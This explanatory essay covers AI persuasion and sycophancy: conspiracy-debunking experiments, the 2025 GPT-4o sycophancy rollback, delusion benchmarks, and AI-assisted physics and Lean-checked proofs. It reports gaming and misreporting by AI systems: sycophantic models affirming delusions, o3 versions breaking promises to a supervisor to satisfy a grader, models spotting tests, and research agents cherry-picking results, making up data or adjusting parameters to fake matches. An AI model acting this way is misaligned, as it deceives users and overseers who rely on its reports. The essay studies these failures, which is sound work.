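A chatbot can also reduce people's false beliefs. In two experiments published in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a chatbot, which then argued against them. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than earlier debunking attempts usually achieved. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why by removing one possible cause at a time in a study of 2,193 Americans.

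Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it. A model summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated how true it was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told some groups that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that the conversation was a debate. For other groups, they told the model to inform rather than persuade, or to write replies about half as long. A second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message written for that participant. The effect persisted across all of these variations.

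The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or arguments. The model still said that the theory was false, so contradiction was much less effective without reasons. Participants' explanations and an analysis of what the AI wrote also linked larger changes to factual argument rather than to rapport or storytelling. Costello and colleagues conclude that people might persuade just as well if they had the same evidence at hand. A friend who wants to correct a shared delusion may therefore be held back more by not knowing the relevant facts than by their manner.

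The "AI" label mattered a good deal in Glickman and Sharot's face task, but the conspiracy dialogues persuaded participants even when they knew the AI was meant to persuade them. This is probably because the partner in the face task gave only a verdict, which participants could judge only by the partner's reputation, while the dialogues gave reasons they could weigh for themselves.

Well-known conspiracy theories are an easy case for a chatbot because it has learned from rebuttals people already wrote. Nobody had written a rebuttal of Brooks's theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison because it tested debunking on theories only days old. Its experiments followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.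 A debunking dialogue reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something irrelevant, or just under 0.4 standard deviations, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a list of the known facts.

Hardly anything was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the model's replies relied less on facts than they do against older theories. They more often included questions about what would count as evidence and advice to be cautious until more was known. A chatbot could respond the same way to a private theory that no expert has examined. The smaller effect suggests that this approach works less well than an existing rebuttal, though the studies differ in other ways. Evidence that the effect carries over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first dialogue, participants were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would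 stay hidden. But the dialogue about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan soon afterwards.

Conversation with a model can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a model argued either for it or against it. A later conversation corrected any false claims the model had made. Whether a persuasive chatbot changes people's minds for the better therefore depends on its instructions and the evidence it selects.

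In the debunking experiments, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the participant's belief. Users with their own theories have to ask for counterarguments, or rely on the developer to have trained the model to offer them unprompted.

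## How user approval trained the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also make a model more agreeable without meaning to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic. The sycophancy came from training, where users' approval of agreeable replies became part of the reward. Users then approved of the more agreeable model that resulted.

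According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

### A reward for pleasing users

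OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

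An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs data give them 5 and 9. If the thumbs data have a weight of w and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − w, the frank answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. Starting from zero, a change that adds 0.2 to w would leave the frank answer ahead, but two such changes together would put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI found that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. But it called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

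In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone whose business plan gets a glowing review may press thumbs-up immediately and discover the plan's flaw three months later, but the training data contain only the thumbs-up.

### The testers' objection

OpenAI had several checks that might have caught the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's experts also talked to it. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy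 as the reason, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a better model and a more flattering one could both have passed. Treating the result as confirmation counted user approval twice, first in shaping the model and then as evidence that the model was good. The offline evaluations did not depend on user approval, but they did not test for sycophancy. Only the expert testers were both independent of user approval and able to notice that something was wrong.

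OpenAI considered holding the update back because of testers' doubts, but launched it after seeing positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers had only a vague unease and the numbers were favourable. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

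The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problems with the model's behavior were clear. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User approval had helped to launch the update, and user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. This may be because users give a thumbs-up to a single pleasant reply, but can complain after a whole weekend of ChatGPT calling every idea brilliant. Allan Brooks began his exchange with the restored version of ChatGPT, which was still sycophantic, eight days after the rollback started.

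### When a whole population trains the model

OpenAI withdrew the update before users' reactions to it could shape another model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a continuing loop in which each model learns from people whose opinions earlier models have influenced. They predict that a population would eventually settle on false beliefs and become too confident for new evidence to change them.

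Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake. In every round, each of them takes a noisy measurement. The AI also combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. The people treat the AI as an independent source, but its announcement already includes their earlier estimates, so they count those twice.

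Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's estimate as being as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor that multiplies recycled confidence each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so recycled confidence grows almost sevenfold in ten round trips, and new measurements soon have almost no effect. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so recycled confidence shrinks and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth.

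In a private chat, N is 2, so lock-in requires at least one side to give the other's view more weight than its own, as a very sycophantic chatbot roughly does. With many users, the condition seems easy to meet only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the left side of the condition would equal λ₂ for any number of people, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities the AI acquires without human data work against lock-in.

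The theorem also guarantees only that the group will miss the true value, perhaps only slightly. Like the guesses about Galton's ox, a hundred independent measurements can average out close to the truth, even though the group is far too sure of the result. The outcome is worse if everyone starts with the same bias.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in words. A hundred agents held opinions on four debates from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an apparent expert that knew only what they had told it. The small model GPT-4.1-Nano played both the agents and the expert. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because the agents received no new evidence and copies of one model may drift in the same direction due to their shared training.

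### Looking for lock-in in real chats

To study people, the researchers used WildChat, a year of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI models. They measured how varied the users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. If lock-in were under way, this variety would shrink over time, and would shrink faster after a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaced the old one.

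Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes the researchers could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same individuals had changed. All six measures of variety showed a decline after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

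Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. Variety can fall without errors increasing, since people may converge on something true or bring the chatbot more similar tasks. The researchers assume only that these chats resemble ChatGPT conversations in general, and OpenAI may not have trained its models on them.

The April update fits the hypothesis only partly. A sycophantic model agrees with a vaccine sceptic and also with the sceptic's doctor, so it could make both more certain without bringing their opinions closer together. Qiu and colleagues similarly expect models that adapt to each user to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

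### What benchmarks find about later models

Since the update, researchers have built tests of whether models affirm delusions. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench runs 30 conversations of 20 turns in which another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting and suggestible user. GPT-5 grades the replies. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports the first safety scores, from summer 2025. GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Because GPT-5 graded its own replies, it may have missed faults in them.

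Scores also depend on the simulated user. Claude 4 Sonnet scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, but *AI induced psychosis* (2025) found that Claude did quite well with a different set of simulated users. Models' assumptions about the user may also change during a conversation. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state these assumptions during Spiral-Bench chats, and all of them increasingly described the user as seeking emotional support, belonging and companionship.

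*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the ChatGPT app with the developer API, using 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into the app by hand and graded the replies. Each instance of a behaviour counted from 1 to 3 depending on its strength, and the scores below are averages per turn.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
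|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o in both the app and the API, but testing through the API exaggerates the improvement. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 in the API and 3.3 in the app. With only 14 conversations in each setting, the difference between GPT-5's harmful behaviour in the app and in the API could be due to chance. GPT-5 was still sycophantic more often than critical. The two human graders often disagreed about individual replies, particularly about what counted as pushing back, but the main results held with either grader's ratings.

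In the app, GPT-4o was most likely to suggest outside help around the fourth turn and became less likely to do so afterwards, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation continued. One assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for about five turns, then abruptly began to escalate, which a test of only a few turns would have missed.

A model's score can also go out of date while its name stays the same. In August 2025, the chat version of GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, the proportions had roughly reversed. The GPT-5 score of 87 on the first Spiral-Bench leaderboard probably belongs to a different version, because OpenAI offered the chat version to developers separately.

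### Tests on real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford-led group that studied the donated logs, tests models on real conversations instead of simulated users. It uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The group gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and graded its next reply. The history often includes earlier endorsements of the delusion, so this is the kind of recovery test the group had called for.

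| Replies | Showing delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

Comparing new models with the original replies exaggerates the progress. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were harmful, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, and its rate was 50.3% when it replied again, compared with 86.2% for the originals overall. Part of that drop may be because the new replies were generated without the app's instructions and memory. Comparing GPT-4o's new replies with GPT-5.4's is fairer and still shows a fall of more than two thirds.

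Newer models are not always better, though. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 gave romantic or other relationship-building replies in 27.0% of cases, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that seldom affirms delusions can also have other faults. The small model Qwen3.5-9B seldom affirmed them, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

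Longer chat histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, 100 extra messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown it. Starting a new chat may therefore help for reasons beyond removing the chatbot's past endorsements.

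### Later versions that sided more with the grader

Benchmarks can fail to reveal that a model behaves well because it is being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

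Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. Tests using harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or company leaders, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

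These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and most of the tests involved coding. The grader was an automated program, so the results don't measure sycophancy towards users. In an online discussion of the work, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one participant suggested using the method to study sycophancy but added that the researchers had barely explored such uses. Still, when thumbs-up ratings form part of the reward, users are part of the grader, so a model that learns to satisfy its grader will learn to satisfy users.

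A model of this kind could also push back against delusions in a test and affirm them elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and submitted the code the user preferred. Models may also be able to recognise DelusionEval, which warns that its anonymisation sometimes put full names with professional titles into casual chats, and that this could have revealed the test.

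### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. That would give testers' doubts more weight than they had in April. It also planned to let users opt in to trying models and commenting on them before release, and to announce small updates more clearly. The published benchmarks cannot show whether the company would now hold back a popular update because a few testers disliked it.

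OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight than before. This would help with the business plan that fails after three months, but it does less to make the checks independent, because satisfaction is still a form of approval. Brooks kept returning to ChatGPT for three weeks, and a survey might well have recorded him as satisfied for most of that time.

OpenAI also measured a 69% fall in sycophancy for free users in early trials of GPT-5, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy evaluation*, a page that collects benchmark results. The listing doesn't include OpenAI's method, but a large fall is consistent with what the research assistants found in the app.

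When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold and that the rapport they had with GPT-4o was gone. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 friendlier. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like the one people had liked in GPT-4o. User approval can therefore influence a model through the company's product decisions, even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not used to train it.

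## A disputed physics paper and machine-checked proofs

User approval was a poor check on the GPT-4o update because it had helped train the update. Researchers who work with AI run a similar risk when only the people and models that produced a result check it. In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5. Several other models had helped check the paper. Within days of his announcement, another physicist argued that the idea did not do what Hsu claimed. A year later, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in topology, and the proof had to pass a check by a program that rejects any proof with a gap.

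### What Hsu's paper claimed

In standard quantum mechanics, the law that governs how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. Physicists call such a theory linear. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored a nonlinear version, in which the law can depend on features of the state, such as the average value of a particle's spin. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether nonlinear theories can be compatible with relativity.

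According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first, if the events are too far apart for light to pass between them. A compatible theory should therefore give the same answer whichever of the two places a physicist works out first. The physicists Tomonaga and Schwinger devised a form of quantum theory that makes this requirement explicit. If Uₓ moves the calculation forward slightly at place x, and Uᵧ does the same at place y, then for every state |Ψ⟩

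UₓUᵧ|Ψ⟩ = UᵧUₓ|Ψ⟩

In a nonlinear theory, the law depends on the state, so a change at x can also alter the law at y. Hsu works out the extra terms that this adds to the requirement, then applies the result to three nonlinear theories. In two of them, the law at one place depends on averages at other places, and both fail the requirement. One of these is a model that Kaplan and Rajendran designed so that no influence travels faster than light. The third is a version of Weinberg's theory in which the law at each place depends only on averages there. It meets the requirement if microcausality holds, which means that the order of two operations at such distant places makes no difference. Hsu then argues that nonlinear theories do not preserve microcausality, and that this one therefore fails too.

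### How the models proposed and checked the idea

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu explains that the project began when he tested several models by asking about a paper he had published in 2014. That paper found that nonlinear evolution would instantly entangle distant systems, linking the results of measurements on them. GPT-5 summarised it perfectly. Later in the exchange, GPT-5 proposed using the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach and produced the equations at the core of the new paper. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri notes that Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint about where to look, but still thinks the idea would be impressive from a graduate student.

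Hsu used one copy of a model to generate each step and another to verify it. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. As Kajuri describes the method, the models criticise and revise for a few rounds, and if they agree, the idea is probably good. Hsu also checked the whole paper himself. He compares a model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius", and warns that non-experts who use AI in frontier research will produce large amounts of subtly wrong work.

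### What the critics said was wrong

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first objected in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that the paper was unnecessary because physicists had known the answer for 35 years. On a closer look he found a more serious problem, which he set out in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper's test detects whether a theory is nonlocal, meaning that the law at one place depends directly on what happens elsewhere, not whether it is nonlinear. He showed this by comparing each of Hsu's three nonlinear examples with a linear one of the same form.

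| Where the law at one place gets its information | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| That place only | Passes | Passes, if microcausality holds |
| Other places at the same time | Fails | Fails |
| Other places at earlier times | Fails | Fails |

Making a theory nonlinear never changes the result of Hsu's test. Yet Weinberg's theory has a well-known conflict with relativity, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified in the early 1990s. Suppose Alice and Bob hold two entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite, and the law for Bob's particle has an extra term that depends on its average spin. Before anyone measures, that average is zero and the extra term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's must point down. Its average spin is now −1, so the extra term appears at once, however far away Bob is. Gisin showed that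 people could use such effects to send signals faster than light. Hsu's test cannot detect this problem because it doesn't include measurements on entangled particles.

Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, also rejects the paper's conclusion, but for a different reason. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the local version of Weinberg's theory satisfies the requirement, contrary to Hsu's claim. The starting state fixes the whole later history of the averages, so the law behaves like an ordinary one that varies over time, and such a law preserves microcausality. Diósi agrees that the theory permits faster-than-light signals, but he attributes them to measurement and says they do not show that the theory's equation depends on the order of calculation. In September, his *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures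 survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026) proved a more general version of his argument.

The two critics therefore disagree about whether Weinberg's theory should pass. Oppenheim thinks it conflicts with relativity, so a good test would reject it. Diósi thinks the test correctly accepts the theory, because the theory meets this particular requirement of relativity. Both reject Hsu's claim that microcausality breaks down. Kajuri doubts the claim too, and points out that Hsu's main argument shows only that microcausality might fail.

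Kajuri judges the paper more favorably overall. A test for nonlocality can still be useful when the nonlocality is hard to see, as it is in Kaplan and Rajendran's model, and he thinks the paper's result about that model may be its most important. He is more worried that Torre and Varadarajan proved in 1994 that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach generally fails in more than two dimensions. GPT-5 had not connected their theorem with the problem.

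Hsu answered both men in comments on their posts. He told Kajuri that the 1994 theorem concerns what happens when many small steps accumulate, while his own condition concerns whether even two small steps agree. This distinction is real, but it doesn't settle what the condition means if the full theory does not exist. He told Oppenheim that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, that Kaplan and Rajendran believe theirs avoids the older objections, and that the question deserves another look using field theory. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the paper was unnecessary, but it doesn't address the later objection that the test detects the wrong property.

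### Whether the verifying models were independent

Hsu made the verifiers partly independent of the generator by using separate copies, which had not taken part in the conversation that produced the idea. Some of the models also came from other companies. This avoids the main problem Allan Brooks had with ChatGPT, which gave him all its reassurances in the same conversation.

The models probably shared other sources of error. They had learned from much of the same physics literature, and they were checking a derivation already presented as a test of nonlinear theories. A verifier can approve every step without checking whether the test detects what it is supposed to. Hsu's earlier paper may have been another shared source of error. Diósi says its finding about instant entanglement holds for the nonlocal theory studied there, but not for the local one in the new paper. If so, Hsu and the models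 started from the same mistaken expectation.

Oppenheim tried the paper on three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None found the flaw when he asked for a review, although GPT-5.1 noticed that the paper contributed nothing new. This alone does not show that their errors are correlated, because they may all be bad at noticing this kind of mistake. If each model had a 90% chance of missing a flaw like this, three independent models would all miss it 73% of the time. Whether or not their errors are correlated, a team that added another model of the same kind would gain little.

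All three models accepted Oppenheim's objection once he had explained it. He sees this as sycophancy, and Gemini's change was abrupt, since it had called the paper a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. But a good referee would also accept a correct objection. To separate the two explanations, someone could give the same models a sound paper and a plausible but false objection to it. A model that also accepts the false objection is responding to the pressure rather than to the argument.

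Stopping when the models agree also gives a flaw repeated chances to get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw each time it reads a draft, and the generator keeps rewriting the draft without removing the flaw until the verifier approves it. The chance that the flaw gets through within five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If five independent verifiers all had to approve the same unchanged draft, the flaw would get through about once in 3,000 attempts.

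Checking one model's work with another does help on some problems. The Spectator describes a system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by repeatedly verifying and refining its answers, while the underlying models typically solved only one. An Olympiad problem is a fixed question that someone else wrote, so the verifier mainly has to find faulty steps. In Hsu's project, GPT-5 also chose the test, and Oppenheim objects to that choice.

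### What peer review added

*Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. The referees seem to have improved it. The notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, call the Kaplan–Rajendran model, the case Kajuri values most, a "referee-driven test case". But the referees did not stop the paper from claiming that nonlinear theories destroy microcausality, which all three critics reject or doubt.

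They may also not have known how the paper came about. Hsu writes in the acknowledgements that he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but does not mention that the main idea came from GPT-5. A reader pointed out this omission in the comments on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025). Hsu has been open about GPT-5's role elsewhere, and Oppenheim gives him credit for it. Still, a referee who knew that a model had proposed the test might have spent more time on whether it was the right one. Another commenter on Woit's post says they received a referee report that a publisher had produced with AI. Nobody has suggested that this happened with Hsu's paper, but reviews produced this way may repeat the verifying models' mistakes.

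Hsu, the models and the referees all judged the paper by reading it. For his table, Oppenheim instead ran the test on theories whose properties he already knew. Anyone on the project could have done the same before publication.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a reader's judgement by writing it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and a short list of permitted axioms, so a fluent explanation makes no difference. A model that rewrites a flawed argument a thousand times may eventually get it past a verifier that sometimes misses the flaw, but barring a bug, Lean will reject every version that is still flawed.

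In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which it attributes to an internal model. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the problem. An ordinary sphere's surface has two dimensions, because someone standing on it needs two coordinates to give their position. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional equivalent. Two spaces match continuously if their points can be paired one to one without tearing in either direction. They match smoothly if the pairing also has no kinks in either direction. Pairing every number with its cube, as y = x³ does, passes the first test but fails the second, because the inverse, the cube root, becomes infinitely steep at zero.

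The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A single exception, known as an exotic sphere, would disprove it. To show that a space was exotic, the model had to rule out every possible smooth pairing with the sphere. It did this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. Lean accepted a proof that an exotic sphere exists, so the conjecture is false.

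The Lean proof omits some of the six papers' claims, including the claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. It also uses a different method from the lead paper, counting solutions, known as monopoles, to equations from physics instead of using a tool called Khovanov homology. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the methods behind the Khovanov argument, is delighted by the result in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*. But because the Khovanov argument has no Lean proof yet, Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense", and has set up a public project to write one. The truth of the conclusion is some evidence for the Khovanov argument, but doesn't rule out a fault in it.

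### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks the statement it receives, so somebody has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. Small differences are easy to miss. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal has instead written that a is less than or equal to b, and Lean will not report an error.

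*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared the formal statement with the conjecture and found that the two correspond. The statement refers to spaces that are "homotopy equivalent" to the sphere, which is generally a looser relation than a continuous match. This makes no difference for the sphere in four dimensions, because of a theorem that Michael Freedman proved in 1982, and the Lean files include a separate statement that the exotic sphere matches the ordinary one continuously. The audit also searched the files for extra axioms and for the marker used in Lean in place of a missing step, and found none outside a template for stating the problem.

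The files they searched run to 327,902 lines, while the statement fits in a few. People therefore need to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. A badly chosen definition elsewhere might make the proof harder to follow, but it could not make the theorem false.

A proof checker would have helped with only part of Hsu's paper. It would have rejected the step from "microcausality might fail" to "microcausality fails". But it would have accepted a correct derivation of the test even without evidence that the test detects nonlocality, because the explanation of what the test is for would not have been part of the proof. Formalising the paper would at least have required Hsu to define "compatible with relativity", and so to decide whether it means that the order of calculation makes no difference or that nobody can signal faster than light. Oppenheim and Diósi disagree on this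 point.

People also have to judge whether a result matters. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians pursue several goals at once, including solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, because a person who solved a hard problem usually understood it better afterwards and could teach others. AI can achieve one goal without the rest. If models produce huge numbers of correct proofs that nobody reads, more problems get solved but understanding hardly changes. Topologists had wanted the exotic sphere answer for decades, and specialists began studying the papers within a day, so that case isn't worrying. But a model could also prove thousands of theorems that nobody had asked about, and Lean would accept those too.

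### Research that no checker settles

Most research doesn't produce a theorem. Suppose a team asks a model to invent a method for training AI, then compares that method with one that human researchers developed and the model hasn't seen. If the human method raises a test score by 20 points and the model's raises it by 5, the model has achieved a quarter of the human gain.

The model's write-up may still describe the method as a breakthrough. The team can correct that because it has a measurement, but someone who reads only the write-up would overestimate the method. The comparison also depends on the model not having seen the human method, because otherwise it might score well without being able to invent anything similar.

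Some research questions have no single number by which to judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions then judged the results and rejected both. Few people could know the questions better, but after months of work these researchers may have favoured their own approach. Because it covers only two questions, the study is better evidence that competent engineering can end in unacceptable research than of how often this happens.

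In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two automated research systems on a task with a known correct answer and found faults that were largely invisible in the final manuscripts. The systems picked favourable benchmarks and chose which results to report after seeing them. They also often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without saying so in their reports. Luo and colleagues recommend auditing the full record of what a system did.

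An expert who supervises closely can find such problems, but it takes work. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper in his own field. He found it tireless and "eager to please". After three days he had a professional-looking paper, then discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. A serious mistake near the start also undermined everything after it. Within about a week he had a version that appeared to be correct. Comparing the plots should have been an outside check, but it stopped being one once Claude could change the parameters to get a match. Allan Brooks's test of his encryption method failed for much the same reason, since ChatGPT both ran it and reported the result.

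### What a team should settle before it starts

These cases suggest that, before seeing any results, a research team should decide what the test is, who will run it, and what would count as failure.

Hsu's project could have used a test like Oppenheim's. Before deriving anything, the team would have listed a few theories and written down which ones a good criterion should accept. Weinberg's local theory would have been an obvious choice because physicists have known about its conflict with relativity since 1990. If the team thought the criterion should reject this theory, the criterion would have failed by accepting it. In the published paper, the theory passes the main calculation, and a separate argument about microcausality, the part the critics trust least, then rules it out. If the team had written down the failure condition first, the pass would have been a warning that the criterion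 might not work, and they would have had to explain it before adding anything.

Whoever runs a test should not be able to change it to suit the result. In a computer experiment, the scoring program and test data should be kept where the model cannot edit them, and a person should read the score directly instead of taking it from the model's summary. In Schwartz's case, the team would fix the parameters first, or at least record every change to them. For a proof, someone who knows the field should write the formal statement before the model starts, so that the model cannot prove an easier theorem instead.

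The definition of failure should include the number of attempts. In *Many AI analysts, one dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse the same data many times, telling some to be sceptical of the hypothesis and others to support it. The instructions shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that used sound methods. A team that runs twenty such analyses and reports only its favourite can find support for almost anything. Reporting all twenty shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. Similarly, a team that uses models as verifiers should decide beforehand how many rounds to allow and how many approvals to require, and it should report the rejections.

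Fixing everything in advance has a drawback, because researchers often learn what the right question is only after some exploring. GPT-5 produced its idea during a conversation Hsu had started for another purpose. A team can explore freely as long as it treats what it finds as a hypothesis and sets the test and the failure condition before trying to confirm that hypothesis.

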